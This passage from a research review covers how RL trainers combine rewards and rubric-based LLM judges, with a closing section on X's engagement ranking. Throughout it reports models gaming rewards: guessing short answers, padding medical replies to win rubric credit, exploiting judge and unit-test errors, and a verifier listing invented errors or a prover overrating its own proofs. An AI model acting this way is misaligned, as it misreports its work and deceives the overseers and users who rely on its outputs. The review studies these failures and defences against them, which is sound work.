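The theorem does not cover the minimum, because the minimum gives nothing for the auxiliary reward alone. But in the two-reward model, the minimum gives careful work no advantage over the shortcut. Both earn 1 with probability η and 0 otherwise, so training tends to favor whichever starts out more common.

In the brevity experiment, taking the minimum of the rewards gave a long correct solution the same reward as a wrong answer. At the start, Qwen3-4B wrote long solutions, and only 0.3 per cent of its responses were both correct and short. A bare guess was right about a fifth of the time. Guessing was therefore probably the easiest way to earn the reward, and the model had no incentive to learn long solutions that it could later shorten.

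The table supports this explanation. With the minimum, the average reward is the share of responses that are both correct and short. That share was 20.5 per cent after training on the minimum and 33.2 per cent after training with the gate, so training on the minimum failed to find a policy that scored higher on the minimum itself. The sum, by contrast, failed because the guessing policy scored higher on it, with an average of 1.21 compared with 1.14 for the policy trained with the gate.

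With negative answers, the minimum gave no reward on about 95 per cent of the problems. Qwen3-1.7B learned slowly from the remaining problems and stopped at a pass@4 of 0.387. Qwen3-4B collapsed, perhaps because a negative guess sometimes earned a reward on the few problems that offered one and nothing on the other problems discouraged it.

Guessing is also hard to unlearn. Another method Li and colleagues tested starts by rewarding brevity and reduces that reward's weight once more than half of the responses are short. The weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B still finished with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222. Training has almost nothing to reinforce when the policy almost never writes out a solution.

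### The log-sigmoid rule

Wang and colleagues (2024) combine rewards using the logarithm of a sigmoid, the curve that PAR applies to a single reward. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the trainer sums log σ(4(r − 0.5)) over all rewards r, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

With graded scores, this rule favours responses that do fairly well on both properties. Two scores of 0.5 give −1.39, while scores of 1 and 0 give −2.25, even though both pairs add up to 1. The rule therefore acts as a soft requirement for both.

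This effect disappears when scores are only 0 or 1. Each contribution is then −2.13 or −0.13, so the total is −4.25 for neither reward, −2.25 for one and −0.25 for both. These totals are equally spaced, as with an ordinary sum. GRPO removes any shared shift or scale, so both rules produce identical advantages. The runs were consistent with this. On Qwen3-4B with brevity, single-attempt accuracy was 0.200 with the log-sigmoid and 0.207 with the sum. These runs don't test the method on graded scores, where its curvature would matter.

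### Why smaller weights often only delay the collapse

Giving the auxiliary reward a small weight w doesn't reduce its effect on prompts where every response is wrong, because GRPO divides the weight out. Suppose all eight responses to a hard prompt are wrong and three of them are short. The short ones each receive w and the others receive 0. The advantages are then 1.29 for the short responses and −0.77 for the others, whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. On such prompts, the policy learns to be short as fast as it would if brevity were the only goal.

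The auxiliary reward's weight does matter in groups with at least one correct answer. Li and colleagues calculated which weights are safe when no response can earn both the primary and auxiliary rewards. If careful work succeeds 90 per cent of the time, any auxiliary weight below the primary one is safe. If it succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the shortcut is already common, even a thousandth of the primary weight is too much, and real training sets contain both kinds of prompt.

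In the experiments with negative answers, Qwen3-1.7B collapsed at every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but accuracy always ended at 0.02 or 0.03. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 was safe with negative answers but not with brevity, so a weight that works with one model or auxiliary reward may not work with another.

Without division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the weight affects the result on every prompt. In the model, the shortcut then wins whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight exceeds ρ. If careful work succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, the auxiliary weight must be below 5 per cent of the primary weight to prevent this.

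### Gates in larger training systems

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, report a similar problem with a reward for good formatting. They trained a 30-billion-parameter agent to answer Chinese medical questions through repeated web searches. When they added a small format reward to the correctness reward, the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. The agent had learned to give an answer, even a wrong one, before it ran out of room, because doing so earned the format reward.

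Lin and colleagues then gave 1 for a correct, well-formatted answer, 0.8 for a correct, badly formatted one and 0 for anything else. This is Li and colleagues' gate with λ = 0.25. With this reward, correctness and format improved together. Lin and colleagues conclude that training will always exploit the weakest part of a reward, but a single pair of training curves can't establish that. The weighted sum that kept Qwen3-4B accurate in Li and colleagues' experiment with negative answers is a counterexample.

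Verma (2026) gives a practitioner's account of the same remedy in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Verma trained a search agent on a reward with five components. The linear version collapsed, so Verma replaced it with a correctness gate based on SiLU (also called Swish), a function that multiplies a number by its own sigmoid. SiLU rises smoothly from zero, so it can serve as a gate when correctness is a matter of degree, such as how many words an answer shares with the right one. Dropping the auxiliary rewards was not a good solution either, because Verma reports that the agent made needless tool calls when the reward had no component for its behaviour. These results come from one person's runs on one or a few graphics processors, so they are more useful as an illustration of gating than as a measure of how well it works.

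In neither case was the auxiliary reward mainly a judgement of quality. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gate a score that comes from a language model. A program checks the final answer and gives a wrong one zero. For a correct answer, an LLM judge splits the reasoning into N steps and labels each as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The reward is then

S × Φ × κ,

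where S is the share of useful steps and κ = 1 / (1 + α log(N + 1)) is a mild penalty for length. Φ is a product of four factors, one for each undesirable label, of the form 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps with that label and λ is less than 1.

For example, suppose a correct solution has ten steps, of which seven are useful, two are redundant and one is an error. With invented values of λ = 0.5 for redundancy and 0.8 for errors, and α = 0.1, S is 0.7, Φ is 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.83 and κ is 0.81. The reward is the product of S, Φ and κ, about 0.47.

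Liu and colleagues call this bounded multiplication. They avoid a sum because brevity could then make up for poor reasoning, and a pure product because a single bad category could reduce the reward to zero. With every λ below 1, no undesirable label can reduce the reward to zero. However, the reward is still zero when the judge finds no useful steps, so a correct answer with no useful steps gets the same reward as a wrong one.

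The gate gives no guidance on problems that the policy never solves. Liu and colleagues therefore train in two stages and use the gated reward in the second. In the first stage, they break hard problems into sub-questions with checkable answers, and a correct answer earns credit only if all the earlier ones are correct. A policy that gets the first and third sub-questions right but the second wrong earns credit only for the first. This rule, also a product, prevents the policy from earning credit for lucky guesses after a wrong answer.

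On one training set, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.8 per cent accuracy with an ordinary correctness reward, 65.9 per cent after the first stage and 66.4 per cent after the second. The second stage also shortened responses by 16 per cent, from 6,948 tokens to 5,815. On another training set, the second stage raised average accuracy from 62.4 to 64.8 per cent, although accuracy on one of the four benchmarks fell by more than 2 points. The gated judge made the reasoning shorter without reducing average accuracy, but these results include no comparison with adding the judge's score. The share of useful steps rose from 60.7 to 64.5 per cent on the first training set. This is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because other language models measured it with the same five labels that the reward had used.

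### When every response passes

Gating an auxiliary reward on correctness has no effect when all the responses in a group are correct. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, study this problem in GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each reward separately within a group and then adds the results. In their example, eight responses are correct, and one has an auxiliary score 0.01 lower than the rest. That response gets a total of −2.47. When four responses are correct with full auxiliary scores and four are wrong, each wrong response gets −1.87. A correct response with a slightly lower auxiliary score can therefore get a lower total than a wrong response in another group.

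Leng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Each task had a gated reward for length, and writing also had a gated score from a reward model. Near the end of training, 16 per cent of the mathematics groups used for training contained only correct responses. Removing the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3, so gating an auxiliary reward does not guarantee that it does more good than harm.

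The CONCUR method adjusts the auxiliary scores in each group as little as possible to meet two conditions. A response with a higher primary score must not get a lower auxiliary score, and responses with the maximum primary score must all get the same auxiliary score.

Suppose four responses have primary scores of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2 and standardised auxiliary scores of 1.10, −1.10, 0.55 and −0.55. CONCUR first averages the auxiliary scores of the two responses with the maximum primary score, so both become 0. The third response now has a higher auxiliary score than they do despite its lower primary score, so CONCUR replaces all three auxiliary scores with their average, 0.18. The fourth keeps its −0.55.

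If the primary score is always 0 or 1, as in mathematics, the auxiliary reward can then no longer favour one correct response over another. It only strengthens the contrast between right and wrong answers, by a factor of at most 2, and has no effect when all the responses are correct. This prevents the policy from gaming the auxiliary score among correct answers, but it also removes the preference for shorter correct answers that Li and colleagues' gate uses to reduce their length.

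A second version of CONCUR lifts the condition at the maximum if the auxiliary score has tended to agree with the primary one. It checks whether the auxiliary score ranks each pair of passing responses with different primary scores in the same order, and lifts the condition while the average agreement is more than two standard errors above zero. It can't run this test when the primary score can only be 0 or 1, since all passing responses are then tied. Leng and colleagues report that, across three models and the four kinds of task, both versions had higher average scores than seven other methods and training without the gated rewards.

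### Trusted and learned gates

The protection a gate gives depends on which score is the gate. Suppose c is an exact check that gives 0 or 1, q is a learned score between 0 and 1, and the reward is c × (1 + q)/2. A wrong response gets no reward, however much it inflates q. Inflating q raises the reward only when the response is correct, and can at most double it. Training may still produce correct answers in a style that the learned score overrates, because standardising the rewards gives small differences in q full weight when every response is correct.

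If the learned score is the gate, an error in it affects the whole reward. Suppose an LLM judge decides whether an answer is correct, and a correct answer earns 0.5, or 1 if it is also short. Careful long solutions are right 30 per cent of the time, and the judge grades them accurately, so they earn 0.15 on average. But the judge also accepts 90 per cent of answers that begin with a certain confident phrase. A short guess with that phrase therefore earns 0.9 on average, six times as much. No other part of the reward can correct the mistake.

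The wrong gate can be worse than no gate. In Li and colleagues' model with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a plain average gives the shortcut a reward of 0.55 and careful work 0.505. Using brevity as the gate, with λ = 1, leaves the shortcut's reward at 0.55 but lowers the reward for careful work to 0.10, which makes the shortcut's lead ten times larger.

To choose the gate, Li and colleagues suggest training the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps and picking the reward that moves the policy least, as measured by the KL divergence per token. An easy shortcut usually produces responses very unlike the model's ordinary ones, so a policy that adopts one moves a long way. Brevity moved Qwen3-4B about four times as far as correctness did. Across both main models and all the tasks, the ratio was between 2.8 and 23, so the test picked correctness every time.

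That success is only modest evidence for learned scores, because every comparison included an exact check of correctness, and most trainers would have chosen that check without a test. Li and colleagues warn that a small movement in the policy does not prove that a reward matches what the trainer wants. If slight padding raised a learned score, for instance, the score might still move the policy very little and so pass the test.

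Many gates fall between an exact check and a pure judgement. Lin and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-Plus, as their evaluator, but it compared responses with short known answers, which leaves less room for error than rating quality. In Leng and colleagues' writing task, an LLM judge decided which criteria a text met, so the primary score was itself learned. Forcing the auxiliary scores to agree with the primary score would preserve the judge's mistakes, even where an auxiliary score was right. A program can also be a poor gate if it checks too little. Li and colleagues cite work in which models learned to exploit the unit tests used to check their code.

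## Experiments with rubrics and language-model judges

Many tasks have no exact check that could serve as a gate. For example, no program can determine whether a reply to a worried parent is good medical advice. Trainers often break such a judgement into a rubric, a list of criteria usually written for one prompt, and ask an LLM judge which criteria a response meets. They then combine the judge's verdicts into a single reward, and the rule they use strongly affects what the policy learns.

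### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two rules. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole list and gives the response one score from 1 to 10.

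The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Under the weighted sum, minor criteria can make up for a missing essential one. If a rubric has one essential criterion and four optional ones, a response that meets only the essential one earns 0.45, while a response that meets only the four optional ones earns 0.55.

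Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. Both the weighted sum and implicit aggregation improved on the untrained model, and implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with training on scores from a judge that had no rubric, it raised results by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In a smaller comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the model trained without a rubric scored 23.9 per cent and the model trained with implicit aggregation scored 35.9 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues found the weighted sum easier to interpret but brittle.

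The HealthBench figures may be too high, because GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both training and evaluation. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge's errors would have looked better than it was. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key.

### Higher coverage and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests for this kind of damage in clinical consultation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward and Doubao-mini as the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge from another model family, then scored the answers to HealthBench questions on two sets of criteria. *Coverage* uses case-specific criteria of the same kind as those used in training. *Appropriateness* uses criteria that practising physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. These test whether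 the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for instance by stating an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller model's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid a wordy referral. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the drop in appropriateness came early, from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

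The researchers also asked two judges to compare answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric or knowing which model wrote each answer. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
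| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing, so a weighted sum of criteria doesn't always do harm. In science they disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's science answers when it compared whole answers, but gave them lower marks for appropriateness when it graded one criterion at a time. Those answers were more complete but less focused, and in the whole-answer comparisons their completeness apparently outweighed their extra length.

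Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a similar reversal in medicine. Three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when judging by the rubric, but the starting policy on 78.4 per cent when judging without it. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics did not cover enough. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 per cent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

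### Grouping the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the sum. It proposes ProRubric, in which a language model sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. The model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold and the failure clause doesn't apply. The reward is the weighted share of groups that pass.

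Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria and a total weight of W, and each criterion holds independently with its own probability. The group's expected reward is then

W × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

Under a sum, raising the probability of meeting the first criterion from 0 to 1 adds W/4 to the expected reward. Under the product, it adds W/8 if each of the other three criteria is met half the time, and 0.73W if each is met 90 per cent of the time. Compared with a sum, the product therefore gives the policy less reward for meeting an easy criterion in a group it usually fails, and more for completing a group it nearly passes.

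Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100. They compared the sum and ProRubric with a plain rule that uses ProRubric's groups but keeps the original wording of the criteria.

| Edit to the answer | Sum | Plain groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
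| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, an answer that dropped its key recommendation and named one more item could score about 6 points higher, if the two effects are additive. Plain grouping removed the gain from naming an item, and ProRubric also penalised the needless test. But even ProRubric deducted only 2.2 points for dropping the key recommendation, the most serious of these faults.

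The next table shows Qwen3-4B's results after training, averaged over three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with one added criterion on relevance and scope | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Plain groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
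| One overall score for the original checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| ProRubric with the same added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Plain grouping, which leaves the wording of the criteria unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric did 1.9 points better, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The gap was clearer in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and the methods that kept the criteria separate or in their original wording recovered at most 3.2.

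An all-or-nothing rule isn't necessary for the improvement. In medicine, one overall score, as in implicit aggregation, and a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group both did as well as ProRubric. Requiring a response to meet every criterion can also leave little to learn from. If 30 criteria each held independently 90 per cent of the time, only 4 per cent of responses would meet them all, and about 70 per cent of GRPO's groups of eight would contain no success. With ProRubric's single group, about two thirds of the sampled groups had identical rewards.

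The table also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Adding one criterion, which asked the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, helped the sum almost as much as grouping did. Some improvement was likely because this criterion resembles what the physicians' criteria measure. Still, the result shows that leaving out a criterion can do almost as much damage as adding up the criteria poorly.

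None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material can still raise the reward. A strong KL penalty brought appropriateness to 53.6 with ProRubric, but reduced coverage to 28.4, near its starting level. Fine-tuning the model on ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did better, with an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric, but it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, by 5.7 points. The result suggests that mild selection by a rubric score can be safe where reinforcement learning on a similar score is not, although the ready-made answers may also have already been better.

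### Why a related judge understates the damage

The researchers repeated the medical evaluation using Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. With this judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points, compared with 28.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and coverage rose by 17.7 points instead of 5.5.

A judge related to the training judge is likely to overrate many of the responses that training favours, as a gold model does when it shares its proxy's errors. Suppose quality falls by 28 points while the training judge's overrating rises by 40. The training judge's scores would rise by 12 points, and the scores of a judge that shares half of this overrating would fall by only 8. Consistent with this, the share of all the physicians' criteria that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 27.5 per cent before training to about 45 per cent after it.

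A weak training judge gives the policy more errors to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent.

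Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic. A judge from another family may therefore share some of the training judge's errors.

### Learned judgements that multiply the reward

Some systems go further than grouping and let a judgement cancel the whole reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images with the reward

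R = m_content × m_format × (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ),

where sⱼ is the score on criterion j after rescaling within the group of responses. The content mask is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. It prevents success on additional criteria from making up for failure on essential ones. The format mask is 0 if the response repeats itself in a loop or mixes languages.

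Because of the rescaling, a response can lose its whole reward when others in its group do better. Suppose three responses score 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 on an essential criterion, and the mask has a threshold of 0.5. Rescaling changes the scores to 0, 0.33 and 1, so the second response fails the mask even though its original score was above 0.5.

Across three training sets, the full system averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for training on the final answer alone. These comparisons changed the rubric, the scoring and the masks together, so they don't show how much the content mask contributed.

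*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) multiplied rewards to train the grader itself. Its *verifier* reads a mathematical proof, lists the errors and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier's reward depended only on its format and on how close its score was to an expert's. It could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing invented errors.

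To prevent this, experts graded a sample of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, on those grades. It checks whether the listed errors exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

R_V = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta,

where s′ is the verifier's score, s is the expert's and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. A correct score with invented errors now earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the analysis 0.

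The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both these grades and the factor used in training, so some of the rise could come from analyses that it overrates.

Shao and colleagues used the same factor in training a model to write proofs and assess them, because the model tended to call its own flawed proofs correct. Its reward was

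R = R_format × [0.76s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta],

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof and s′ is the model's own. A model that writes a worthless proof and claims full marks earns 0, but one that admits the failure and explains it accurately earns 0.24. An error by the meta-verifier can change this reward by at most 0.24, whereas in the verifier's training it can remove the entire reward. Human experts graded the final model's competition proofs and awarded it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. That is good evidence for the whole system but doesn't isolate the effect of the meta-verifier.

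*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) multiplies the rubric score by a gentler factor, (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of a response's grades for relevance, coherence and concision. Padding can reduce a response's reward by at most half, and a response with a rubric score of zero gets no reward, however good its style. Every version tested included this factor, so its own effect remains unknown.

### Credit for content that isn't there

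A judge can credit a response that contains nothing relevant to the criterion. Fan and Yoon found that judges credited empty assurances and generic safety advice, and tested this on 1,000 responses that a judge had marked as meeting a criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted everything the criterion required and left the generic statements. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, still gave credit in 82.0 and 69.8 per cent of cases, respectively. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the judges gave credit in 93.1 and 95.0 per cent. Deleting the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference, although incomplete deletions could explain some of the remaining credit.

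In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives three scores on each criterion, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score is used. Removing these checks and a related cap on unsupported claims lowered results by 1.22 points on a medical benchmark and 2.59 points on a dental one, with one training run per version. The full method also rewrites unclear criteria and adjusts their weights during training. On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, it beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points but Dr. GRPO by only 0.4 to 1.8, so changing the training algorithm alone brought most of the improvement.

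Yu and colleagues made their judge harder to fool by limiting the language model's task and the information it receives. Where a criterion has a definite answer, the model only extracts the answer from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model receives neither the image nor the correct answer, so it can't fill in something the response left out. The researchers tested the judge on 1,000 deliberately bad responses and measured how often it gave undeserved credit.

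| Judge | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Can see the image | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Can see the correct answer | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program to check answers | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four versions were about 95 per cent accurate on ordinary responses, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the differences between them. All four rarely gave credit to irrelevant responses. Even the full method gave undeserved credit to 18 per cent of the adversarial responses, so a policy could still find many ways to exploit it.

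Other defences change the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work in which policies fooled judges with wordy assessments of their own answers, so the researchers added criteria against such tricks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training, and describes a method that leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step so that the policy doesn't optimise a fixed rubric.

### What held-out judges can establish

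That random-subset method comes from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also has a stronger judge from another model family grade the policy every 20 steps. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's falls, the trainer has good reason to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the panel's score peaked midway through training, but the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

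When two judges disagree about whether a response meets a clear criterion, at least one of them is wrong, but when they agree, they may just share an error. Rankings are safer to rely on than absolute scores. GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained medical model 33.7 for appropriateness and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave it 54.1, but the two judges ranked eleven models in a similar order (rank correlation 0.84).

Human grades can show how far to trust a judge. On HealthBench's physician labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on a balanced measure of agreement, and the average physician scored 0.65. On complex responses, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57. The labels don't cover the newly trained policies' answers, so the judge could be less reliable on those.

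Researchers can also test their detection methods by introducing a known error. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add chosen biases to the training judge so they can observe when the policy begins to exploit them. This approach can't show how common such biases are in ordinary judges.

A held-out judge can't determine what the trainer should value. The two judges disagreed on the science answers partly because they weighed completeness against length differently, and a third judge would only add another weighting.

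## Field evidence from engagement-based ranking

Social media companies rank posts by learned scores, so their feeds show how such scores behave when real people have something to gain from them. Researchers who study feeds have less control than those who train small models. They usually can't change the score, and no gold score exists for what a post is worth to its reader, so most of them compare what a feed promotes with what its users say they want.

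### From predicted actions to exposure

In the documentation of its ranking code, X (2026) describes how the platform, formerly called Twitter, fills its "For You" feed. The system first gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, along with strangers' posts that a model matches to the user's interests. It discards duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network then takes the user's past likes, replies and other actions and predicts, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions. Most are welcome, such as a like, a reply or a repost, but the list also includes muting or blocking the author, reporting the post and marking it "not interested". The score is a weighted sum,

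score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …,

with negative weights for the unwelcome actions. The system sorts the posts by score and shows the highest. X says it has removed every feature that engineers had designed by hand, so the network learns what is relevant from engagement alone.

The May 2026 documentation gives no weights, but X added them to the code in August. According to Social Media Today, copying a post's link counts for about 20, a reply for 5, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5. A mute counts for −59 and a report for −234.

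Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post with travel advice, a 1 per cent chance of replying and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it. Its score from these three actions is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or 0.077. The same user has a 4 per cent chance of liking an insulting post, a 4 per cent chance of replying and a 0.05 per cent chance of reporting it, for a score of 0.02 + 0.20 − 0.117, or 0.103. The insulting post ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. If the insulting post's chance of being reported were 0.07 per cent, its score would be 0.056 and it would rank lower. The order therefore depends on whether the model can distinguish a report rate of 5 in 10,000 from one of 7 in 10,000, and it has few reports to learn from.

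According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide whose author traced the code with the help of AI, the weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, and the formula doesn't count the reports a post has already received. Some commentators were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. According to a comment in the code, the weights also account for how common each action is, so a large weight may only mean that the action is rare.

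X then multiplies the sum. According to the same guide, strangers' posts keep 75 per cent of their score. If several posts by one author compete for places in a feed, the second keeps 62.5 per cent and the third about 44 per cent. These figures match the formula in the code, which Mintlify reproduces in its documentation: after n earlier posts by the same author, the multiplier is

(1 − f) × dⁿ + f,

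with a floor f of 0.25 and a decay d of 0.5. Posting in bursts therefore brings less and less for each post, but even the tenth keeps a quarter of its score.

A higher score matters to people who post because readers look mostly at the top of a list. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, measured this with 585 people who browsed screenshots of Reddit's popular feed. Each screenshot showed the same ten posts in a rotated order, and participants picked one to three that they would like to read. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds that a participant would pick it by about 40 per cent. If a quarter of people would pick a post at the top, about a sixth of people would pick it in those lower places. Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices, and their ratings of a post's quality didn't change significantly with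 its rank.

A higher rank therefore brings a post more attention, and with it followers, influence and sometimes income, without making the post seem any better. Rank also distorts the clicks a model learns from, unless engineers correct for position. The participants had to choose from ten posts on a static page, so the experiment can't show how steeply attention falls in an endless feed.

### What users say they want

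A change in ranking can have three effects. The feed selects different posts from among those already written. Over weeks or months, posters notice what does well and write differently. Users may also change, by following other accounts, reacting to other things or revising their opinions. Comparing a platform before and after the change measures only the combined effect. To separate the three, researchers have to hold something fixed, such as the stock of posts.

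In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) held the posts fixed in an audit of Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their engagement-based feed and hid the feed during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then saw the tweets from both lists in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

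Milli and colleagues found that the engagement feed contained more emotional tweets and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the chronological list, and that its political tweets made readers feel worse about those opponents. They had registered these predictions in advance. They had also expected the engagement feed to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, on the assumption that good moods bring users back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They did not prefer the political tweets chosen by the algorithm, although it chose them by predicting what readers would engage with.

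Both lists drew on existing tweets, so the differences between them come from selection and not from how posters or users might later respond to a new ranking. The result still depends on what people mean when they say they want to see a tweet, since some may give the answer they think reflects well on them. The finding on stated preferences concerns political tweets, so it doesn't show that users would prefer a chronological feed overall.

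In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with users' broader values. They surveyed 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. The researchers used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. They left out posts from accounts the person didn't follow, to separate the effect of the ranking from that of the person's choice of whom to follow.

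For each user, the researchers then calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The values in posts from followed accounts correlated moderately with the user's own values, at 0.30 on average, while the values that the ranking promoted correlated with the user's own at −0.15 on average. The ranking promoted posts about rule-following, security and tradition most, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

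The researchers also recorded what participants did on X in the next 24 hours. The table gives the average correlation between participants' own values and the values in the posts that the ranking promoted or that participants liked, reposted or replied to.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
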